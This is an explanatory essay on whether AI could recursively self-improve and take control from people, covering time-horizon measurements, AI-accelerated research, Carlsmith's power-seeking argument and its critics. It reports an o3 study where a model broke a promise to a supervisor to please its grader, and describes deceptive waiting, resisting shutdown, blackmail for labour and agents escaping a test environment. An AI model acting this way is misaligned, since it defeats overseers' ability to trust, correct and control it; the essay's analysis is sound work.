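Larson's observation is a good reply to anyone who thinks self-improvement comes automatically with intelligence. But Chalmers starts by supposing that people have already built a human-level machine. They would then have a method that works at least up to their own level, and it would be quite a coincidence if it stopped working exactly there. People have also built machines that beat them in particular fields, such as chess, and Claude outpaced Alpöge on part of the Riemann proof. None of these machines is smarter than its makers in general, so Larson's observation still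 holds, but it's weak evidence about something nobody has been in a position to try.

A machine would have other advantages over its designers, because its owners could copy it and run it faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The automated researchers might make progress through numbers even if none was cleverer than a good human researcher.

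In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport called the idea a "warmed-over" trope that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. He argues that AI companies don't know how to build superintelligence, so they claim that their models will work it out, which lets them avoid discussing technical details. Newport thinks that many key innovations are still missing and that simply making language models bigger won't be nearly enough.

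The idea is old, but that doesn't make it false. The complaint about missing detail is fairer, since neither Good nor Chalmers described how a machine would improve itself. But Newport doesn't name the missing innovations in his post either, so his "many" is hard to check. The idea also has some technical content now, because economists have modelled the conditions under which the feedback would accelerate, and researchers have begun to measure how much AI contributes to AI research.

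### When does the feedback accelerate?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that research gets harder as it advances, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. One of his examples is the computer chip. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

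A simple model can show how much harder research has to get before it stops an explosion. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let *I* be the research accumulated so far and *S* the capability of AI, which here means only how fast it does research. Suppose AI does all the research, so that *I* grows at rate *S*, and suppose that

S = I^r

The exponent *r* describes how strongly capability grows with accumulated research. If *r* is 2, doubling the accumulated research quadruples capability. If *r* is 0.5, doubling capability takes four times the accumulated research. The table assumes that the first doubling of capability takes 12 months.

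| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 12, 24, 48 months | about 1,020 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12 months | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times as much | 12, 8.5, 6 months | 3.3 years |

Research gets harder in every row. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the previous one, but the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. With *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, so even at twice the speed the AI needs twice as long as it did for the previous doubling. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

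Thorstad therefore has to show that research gets harder faster than the researchers get better, not just that it gets harder. Chips may be a poor example of this. Between 1971 and 2014 the research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. If accumulated research grew roughly in step with the effort, each doubling of research brought about five doublings of transistors, so *r* was near 5. This figure doesn't carry over to AI, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do research twice as fast.

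Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in ability at games such as chess. This is closer to what matters, but whether the gains look steady depends on the scale. Every extra 400 points on the usual chess rating multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. It is even less obvious how to score the ability to do AI research, and the value of *r* depends on the scale chosen.

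### Computing power and experiments

With *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that capability would become infinite after about 41 months. No real machine can be infinitely capable, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

It leaves out the need for experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether their ideas work, and this takes chips, electricity and time. Suppose that *r* is 2, but that after the third doubling a shortage of computing power keeps research from going any faster. The first three doublings would take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, the next three would take 6, 8.5 and 12, and later ones would take longer still. Capability would still reach 64 times its original level in about four and a half years, which is unusually fast progress but not an explosion. The limit might move, because companies can buy more chips and better algorithms can get more out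 of each experiment, but new chip factories and power stations take years to build.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for such limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They note that the program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, while a similar cycle of practice and improvement took more than two decades for self-driving cars. Driving errors, unlike mistakes in a practice game, can kill people, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy.

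They also think adoption will be slow. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They cite a sepsis-detection tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They think even the spread of chatbots is less impressive than it looks, because 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

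In a detailed reply to these arguments, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. Self-driving cars may therefore have taken decades because current AI needs so much data, and future AI may need less. The group also thinks that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without waiting for their hospitals' approval.

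The driving example is weaker than it looks, because software that learns to drive quickly must still be shown to be safe. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a company needs hundreds of millions of miles of evidence to show that its cars kill fewer people. Showing that a drug improves five-year survival also takes years.

But AI companies don't need a hospital's permission to use AI in their own research. The AI Futures Project has the stronger argument here, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point. They write that their case for slow effects would hold even if progress in AI methods could speed up without limit, because they expect the benefits and risks to come mostly from using AI in the world. But they doubt that research will speed up so much, partly because AI researchers tend to crowd around a few popular ideas, and they expect automation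 to increase gradually, not in one sudden leap. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no leap, but replies that exponential growth is gradual too and can still be dangerously fast.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times paid experts on a set of tasks, then has an AI agent try each task about six times. It fits a curve to the results that shows the probability of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%.

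The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take human experts, though people often take them to be how long the AI works alone. AI agents usually finish much faster. An AI with that horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the human times are those of competent people who are new to the project.

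The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. Since 2024 it has doubled much faster, though the exact rate depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

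Estimates for the longest tasks are very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and had often guessed how long they would take a human instead of measuring it. Cotra also doubts that very long tasks are very different from shorter ones. A month-long project can usually be broken into pieces, whereas debugging a single failing test can't usefully be split among several people. An AI that reliably does two weeks' work might therefore manage much larger projects by giving the pieces to copies of itself, although someone still has to divide up the work well.

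A shorter doubling time isn't necessarily a sign of self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a similar acceleration, starting in April 2024, in a separate index that combines many tests. The acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, so a better training method may explain it even if AI did none of the research.

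The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. METR's November update added some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Even in programming, automatic tests can overrate AI's work. METR's *Notes* cite a March finding that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

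Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of actual work inside OpenAI and Google contradict METR's chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon ten to twenty times shorter than a working week.

The same data give sceptics less support on how fast the agents are improving. In March the agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October their success on the longer tasks had risen to 35%. Doubling the length of a task lowers success by about ten percentage points, so a gain of more than twenty points means the horizon doubled roughly twice in seven months, which is close to METR's rate. However, Naam finds much slower growth between June and October when the standard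 is 80% success, which is more useful for work that nobody wants to check. METR's chart probably overstates how much real work AI can do, but it may not overstate the speed of improvement by much.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Programmers have used software to write software for decades. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on AI research in July 2025. Its paper *When AI Builds AI* reports that some of the experts there saw AI's growing role in that research as a continuation of this practice, while others saw it as the start of a rapid acceleration.

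Anthropic has since estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least did large parts of the task under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

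IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged the level of automation, so Anthropic relied on its own AI to assess Claude's contribution. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises access for outside evaluators, which should help with this problem.

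Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up progress. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to AI. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

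METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

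The main evidence is an index that combines many tests. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

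METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is the most important number in the assessment, because only the part of the speed-up that AI caused is evidence of feedback, but it is also one of the least certain.

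Employees who used the most capable internal model reported a much bigger effect. They thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, something else must have held the company back, since its models improved only twice as fast. A twelvefold gain on 55% of the work and none on the rest would produce that doubling. But the employees may have overestimated. In an earlier review, METR (2026) gave little weight to a similar survey at Anthropic, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Code counts aren't much more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day by the spring of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

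METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it admitted that its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Outsiders can't check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that publishing what drives the speed-up might give other companies a road map.

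Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the assessment as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. That is a lot to infer from one acceleration. In the simple model, an *r* above 1 would produce a series of ever shorter doublings while computing power stayed the same. Anthropic has reported only one acceleration, and AI companies were buying more computing power at the time. The assessment is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, which Newport's talk of a trope doesn't account for, but it doesn't show whether the feedback will keep accelerating progress or fade.

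### Direction, speed and scale

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) offers a useful way to sort these disagreements. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction combines a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go.

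Williams is sceptical about the speed and scale of the predicted change. He holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and few claims are more extraordinary than a prediction of the fastest transformation in history within a few years. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction in which AI is heading. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gradually do more of the research, and Thorstad's argument about diminishing returns is compatible with AI continuing to improve. Larson's objection does dispute the direction, because if no designer can build something smarter than itself, AI is not heading for superintelligence.

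However, agreeing that AI will keep improving may be of little use without agreeing on how fast. AI improves forever in every row of the table, but a thousandfold gain takes 3.3 years in one row and about 1,020 years in another, and a government would have no reason to treat the two alike. Williams replies that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the fast version might be right. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in societies' decisions.

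## Would a very capable AI take control from people?

However quickly AI improves, greater ability doesn't amount to takeover. The system would also have to act against people's wishes, and people would have to be unable to stop it. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others think this could happen without any hatred or sudden awakening on the machine's part. Their argument has four steps:

1. Very capable AI systems will pursue goals.
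2. Training may give them goals that their developers didn't intend.
3. Most goals give a system some reason to gain power.
4. People may fail to stop it.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) sets out one of the most careful versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He is concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The argument doesn't rely on very rapid self-improvement or on a single system coming to rule the world.

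### From goals to power

In this argument, having a goal means choosing actions because they are expected to lead to some result. Carlsmith's example is a traveller who wants to get to New York, and so buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. A machine could choose actions in this way without feeling anything.

Many people doubted that language models had goals even in this thin sense, because they thought the models only predicted text and imitated a helpful assistant. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the reply in the scenario *AI 2027* was that companies would train models on tasks such as coding and hacking, because they wanted systems that could finish long jobs. This training would reinforce whatever led to success.

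The goals can go wrong in two ways. First, a developer may ask for the wrong thing, as people do with genies in stories. Schneier (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that "in human language, goals are always underspecified". The standard illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible that turns the whole world, including the people in it, into paperclips.

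A developer may also reward the right thing and get a system that has learned something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a game-playing program whose trainers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The program learned to run to the right, which had earned the same reward in training.

Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise this second problem most in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers don't write a modern AI's goals line by line. In an interview that Dotterrer quotes in *In Defense of Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky compares them to people who build a planter in which a plant grows by itself. The book also compares training to evolution, which favoured people who found enough calories but produced people who invent calorie-free sweeteners. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise develop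 a goal that coincided with helpfulness only during training.

The third step is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Whatever a system's goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has more money and computing power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. The robot therefore has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on survival itself.

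Carlsmith thinks an AI that wanted power would work against the people trying to contain it, which would make its failure different from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread.

An AI might also wait before trying to take control. Bostrom pointed out that a weak system with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour in tests may prove little. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and adds the condition that some systems know they are AI and can tell whether they are in training or in use, which this kind of pretence requires.

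Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone can say how a superintelligence would win. They compare it to a game against the best chess program, in which a human player can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they forecast that everyone will die if people build a superintelligence with methods like today's. The four steps support a much weaker conclusion, since two of them are qualified with "may".

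### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that the fear of AI takeover confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find ways to reach a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. People often want to dominate each other because they descend from animals that competed for mates and food. Engineers don't need to build that desire into a machine.

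Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate. His "orthogonality thesis" says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal, so he concludes that we can't count on a very intelligent machine to be kind. Pinker's point is a good answer to films in which robots crave power. In the takeover argument, though, power is only a means to other goals, so a machine without any competitive instincts could still have a reason to seek it.

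Pinker's point does weaken the popular argument that people control the fate of chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent machine would control the fate of people. Carlsmith calls this argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can steer much of the process that produces AI.

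A sceptical essay in Persuasion describes the fear of AI takeover as a belief that AI systems will spontaneously "grow their own goals" and decide to exterminate people as a nuisance. But the argument doesn't require goals to arise spontaneously. The program that ran to the right got its goal from its training, although its trainers had rewarded it for something else. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan, in Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compares it to aliens landing tomorrow. Unlike an alien landing, though, very capable AI is something people are trying to bring about.

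Pinker's other argument is harder to answer. He finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to take over the world and yet so stupid that it misunderstood a request for paperclips. The usual reply is that the machine might understand the request and not care. Carlsmith imagines an AI designed to lose at chess. As it became more intelligent, it would get better at losing, not decide that it ought to win. This example shows that such a machine is conceivable, but it would be more useful to know whether training ever produces a system that understands what its developers want and does something else.

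### Did training teach o3 to please its grader?

In July 2026 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a study with OpenAI on whether models aim for high scores in training or aim to do what their developers want. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. Models with either aim behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader.

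The researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader liked one style of programming and OpenAI's leadership liked the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. None of the documents described how an AI had behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. If each copy adopted the style its own documents attributed to the grader, the model was probably trying to please the grader.

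The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at successive stages of one training run. They used trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and 14 sets of programming tasks. They also tested conflicts between the grader and users, between the grader and an invented European law, and between users and that law. Averaged over the tasks, the later versions followed the grader more than the early one did, whoever the other party was. The model's behaviour changed much less between versions when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

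Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted finished tasks.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
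|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would probably run the tests, made the promise and broke it. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript because it was striking, so it is weak evidence of how often the model reasoned this way. But in this case the model understood what its developers wanted and did something else, which is the behaviour Pinker found absurd.

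The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any of the documents, so the big change was the drop to 9% when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. That could reassure developers, because it means a good grader gets good behaviour. The worry is what such a model does when the grader makes mistakes or nobody is checking.

The study has serious limits. It covers one training run, without the safety training that a company would normally add, and uses mostly short programming tasks. The rise was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, including the most realistic of the original four. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. When the researchers tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, it usually identified that party. But for a model trained to please users,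 it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets.

More importantly for takeover, a model whose goal is a good mark on its current task has little obvious reason to pursue anything else. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in the extreme case such a model might try to seize control of the grading, but o3 didn't do this in their experiments. They also can't tell whether the model pursued approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else. So the study is decent evidence that training can instil the wrong goal, but very weak evidence that such a goal leads a model to seek power.

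### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a very capable AI would usually seek power. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. To illustrate the idea with a toy example, suppose a machine can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, shutdown comes first in only six of the 24 possible rankings. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the best choice is to keep running. If continuing offered 99 outcomes instead of three, the proportion would be 99%.

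Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as the ability to achieve many different goals. They proved that in a broad class of decision problems, the best strategy for most goals tends to keep options open.

Thorstad, whose case against an intelligence explosion rested on diminishing returns, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that such theorems fall well short of supporting the fear of takeover. Developers train a system towards particular behaviour rather than drawing its goal at random from the 24 in the toy example. If they consistently reward it for accepting shutdown, counting the possible goals is little help in predicting which one it will end up with. The theorems also concern perfect strategies, which no real system has. And a system that prefers having three possible outcomes to one is still far from disempowering humanity.

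Thorstad seems right about this. Instrumental convergence is a claim about which means would be useful to a system with a lasting goal. We can't infer from it how hard a real system will pursue those means when it could fail, or when its training has discouraged it from trying. Carlsmith's argument survives this objection fairly well because he deliberately avoided relying on mathematical models of perfect goal-seekers, but he has to use a guess instead of a theorem.

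### Weak goals and near misses

In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that useful AI systems will pursue goals as single-mindedly as the argument for AI takeover assumes. Pursuing goals is a matter of degree. People hold down jobs while wanting inconsistent things and forgetting or giving up on some of them, and a machine might be commercially valuable even if it did the same. A system that pursues its goals only loosely, or only for a limited time, has much less reason to gather power.

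That's plausible for AI that answers questions. It is less plausible for the agents that companies are now competing to build, because customers want them to keep working on a job for days and get around obstacles. Still, nobody has shown that persistence within a job leads to ambition beyond it.

Grace also thinks an AI's values might be close enough to ours. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out a single ingredient could ruin the future. Grace replies that a face is also easy to ruin by leaving something out, yet programs can generate pictures of human faces without omitting features such as the nose. The programs learned this from examples, without a programmer writing down what makes a face. Perhaps machines can learn what people value about as well.

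The late version of o3 suggests a problem with this comparison. Anyone can see whether a picture of a face is missing its nose, but developers may not find out in time whether a model's goal is to satisfy them or its grader, because both goals produce the same behaviour until they conflict. A small error also matters more when a very powerful system acts on it. But Grace is right that "not exactly our values" doesn't mean "disastrous values", and people who argue that AI will take over often treat the first as if it implied the second.

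Grace's cleverest objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and a large company can do far more than any individual, yet companies haven't disempowered humanity. Carlsmith had noted that the abilities and values of a company's people restrain it, and that a company without people would lack both restraints. That is a good answer for machines far beyond human ability, but Grace's comparison is still reassuring for AI that is about as capable as a big company.

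### Power stations, chips and people

An AI can't run without computers, and people make the chips, run the power stations and repair the cables. An AI that turned against these people would seem to be cutting off its own supply of power and hardware.

Carlsmith takes the obstacles to an AI takeover seriously. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and new technology often needs laboratories and physical experiments, which are slow and hard to hide. The world's infrastructure is built for human bodies. A rogue system would have to hack through the defences of its own time, which other AI may have strengthened, and well-behaved AI systems might help people fight it.

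But a machine that depends on people has a reason to keep them working, which doesn't mean it has a reason to obey them. Carlsmith lists ways an AI could get human labour, including pay, promises, persuasion and blackmail. It could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling things people want. It could also wait until robots do more of the work. People may depend on the machine too. If a system had spread enough copies of itself, people might be able to remove them only by shutting down the internet or destroying most of the world's computers, which they might be unwilling to do.

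The strength of the objection therefore depends on when and how the takeover would happen. An AI that killed everybody next year would soon stop working, because people still run the factories and power grids it needs. The objection is much weaker if machines already run them, and it has almost no force against a takeover in which people remain alive and employed but no longer make the important decisions.

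People would also react to early incidents. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might steal money or seize infrastructure in a series of increasingly serious incidents, each of which people contain. These could lead to recalls, laws and treaties. Countries such as the United States built fewer nuclear power stations after several nuclear accidents, and most countries have refused to clone human beings. He sees two main ways this could fail. AI may improve too fast for anyone to learn from the incidents, or safe systems may cost more or do less than risky ones, so careful companies lose out to careless ones.

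### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith split his argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He chose 2070 as the deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

| By 2070 | Chance, given the rows above | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning, strategically aware AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
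| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build safe versions than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

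The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 5%. The last row is the chance that takeover would ruin humanity's future, so the product of the first five rows, 5.4%, is closer to an estimate of takeover itself. The trillion dollars in the fourth row is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Carlsmith thought a world that had suffered that much would be in serious trouble, but would still have a better than even chance of avoiding complete disempowerment.

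He didn't treat the figure as precise. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports a similar figure from an Anthropic researcher during the public warnings of September 2026. That figure was for human extinction within ten years, a far more drastic prediction.

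The first two premises are that people can build such AI and that they will want to. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has settled both, and who keeps Carlsmith's other numbers, gets 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. His original estimate was about half that because it allowed for the chance that nobody would build such AI, which is a separate question from how the AI would behave.

Soares, who had commented on an early draft, objected that multiplying many stages biases the answer downward. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". One cause is that people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 80% for any premise can't get a result higher than about 26% from six premises, however strong the case is.

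Another cause is that the premises tend to be true or false together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that controlling AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy, and that three things can go wrong, each with a probability of 90% if control is hard and 10% if it is easy. Each has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The true chance that all three go wrong is 36.5%, because if the first does, control is probably hard and the others will probably follow. The correct estimates to multiply are 50%, 82% and 89%, since each should assume that the earlier things have already gone wrong.

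Multiplying the probabilities is valid because Carlsmith asked for each one on the assumption that the earlier premises held. But people may not raise their later estimates nearly enough to reflect that assumption. Carlsmith knew about this danger and restated the argument with only three premises. He again got about 5%, but this was a weak test because he had kept the numbers consistent with his first version. He also pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

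The estimate could also be too low because AI might take over in a way that doesn't satisfy all six premises. Or it could be too high. Carlsmith admitted that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and that he had discussed the subject most with friends and colleagues, who mostly shared his concern. Soares has shown that 5% isn't a neutral starting point, but his objection doesn't establish a higher number. It's also unclear whether such probabilities mean much.

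### Warning or negligence?

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems in July, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

Astral Codex Ten sees this as the kind of failure the takeover argument predicted. The agents were trying to succeed at a cybersecurity test, and in a sense they only did what OpenAI had told them to do, but the same is true of the paperclip maximiser. On this reading, training for success produced agents that pursued it in ways their developers hadn't intended, and more capable agents could do the same with worse results. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* concludes more broadly that arguments that were once theoretical are coming true. The organisation has ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe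 within one to ten years.

Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, blames the attack on "sloppiness". The test measured how well AI could attack computer systems, so he sees nothing sinister in the model attacking one. Everyone in the industry knows that language models come up with odd plans, he says, and a careful company would have prevented its agents from carrying out this one. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned about such an incident while it was racing to catch up with Anthropic, and that its staff were unsurprised. He thinks it is nonsensical to suggest that a language model might develop malicious intent, because the model doesn't change as it runs. He worries instead about how reckless OpenAI has become, and has since argued that pursuing superintelligence can do real harm even if nobody knows how to build it.

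Newport is probably right about the negligence, and Astral Codex Ten accepts that OpenAI may have botched the test's safeguards. But the takeover argument doesn't depend on malice. Newport himself describes software that repeatedly prompts a model for plans and carries them out over long periods without human supervision. That is enough for the system to have a goal in Carlsmith's sense, even if the model inside never changes. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, doesn't think the system formed any motive of its own, but he still regards the break-in as a wake-up call.

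The incident is limited as evidence for takeover in much the same way as the o3 study. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and there is no sign that they sought lasting power over anyone. Astral Codex Ten mentions the economist Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as the agents did in July, and one that has left its owner's servers and is working to avoid human control.

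The incident is more useful as evidence of whether people would notice and respond. The other company detected the break-in, but according to Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI didn't know about it until that company got in touch. Members of Congress have since proposed a law that would require AI companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly.

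Newport offers negligence as a reason for most people not to worry, but Carlsmith considers it one of the main dangers, because he expects many failures to come from companies that release systems they don't fully understand while competing with less cautious rivals. They disagree about whether ordinary precautions will still be enough for much more capable systems, and a break-in by today's agents can't settle that.

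## Are the warnings a product of money or ideology?

Many of the people who warn about AI takeover work for companies racing to build very capable AI. Some critics therefore argue that they give these warnings because frightening talk sells the product, or because they have a faith in technology that resembles a religion. Other critics object that the warnings, whatever the motive, distract people from harm that AI already does.

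### Salesmen or prophets?

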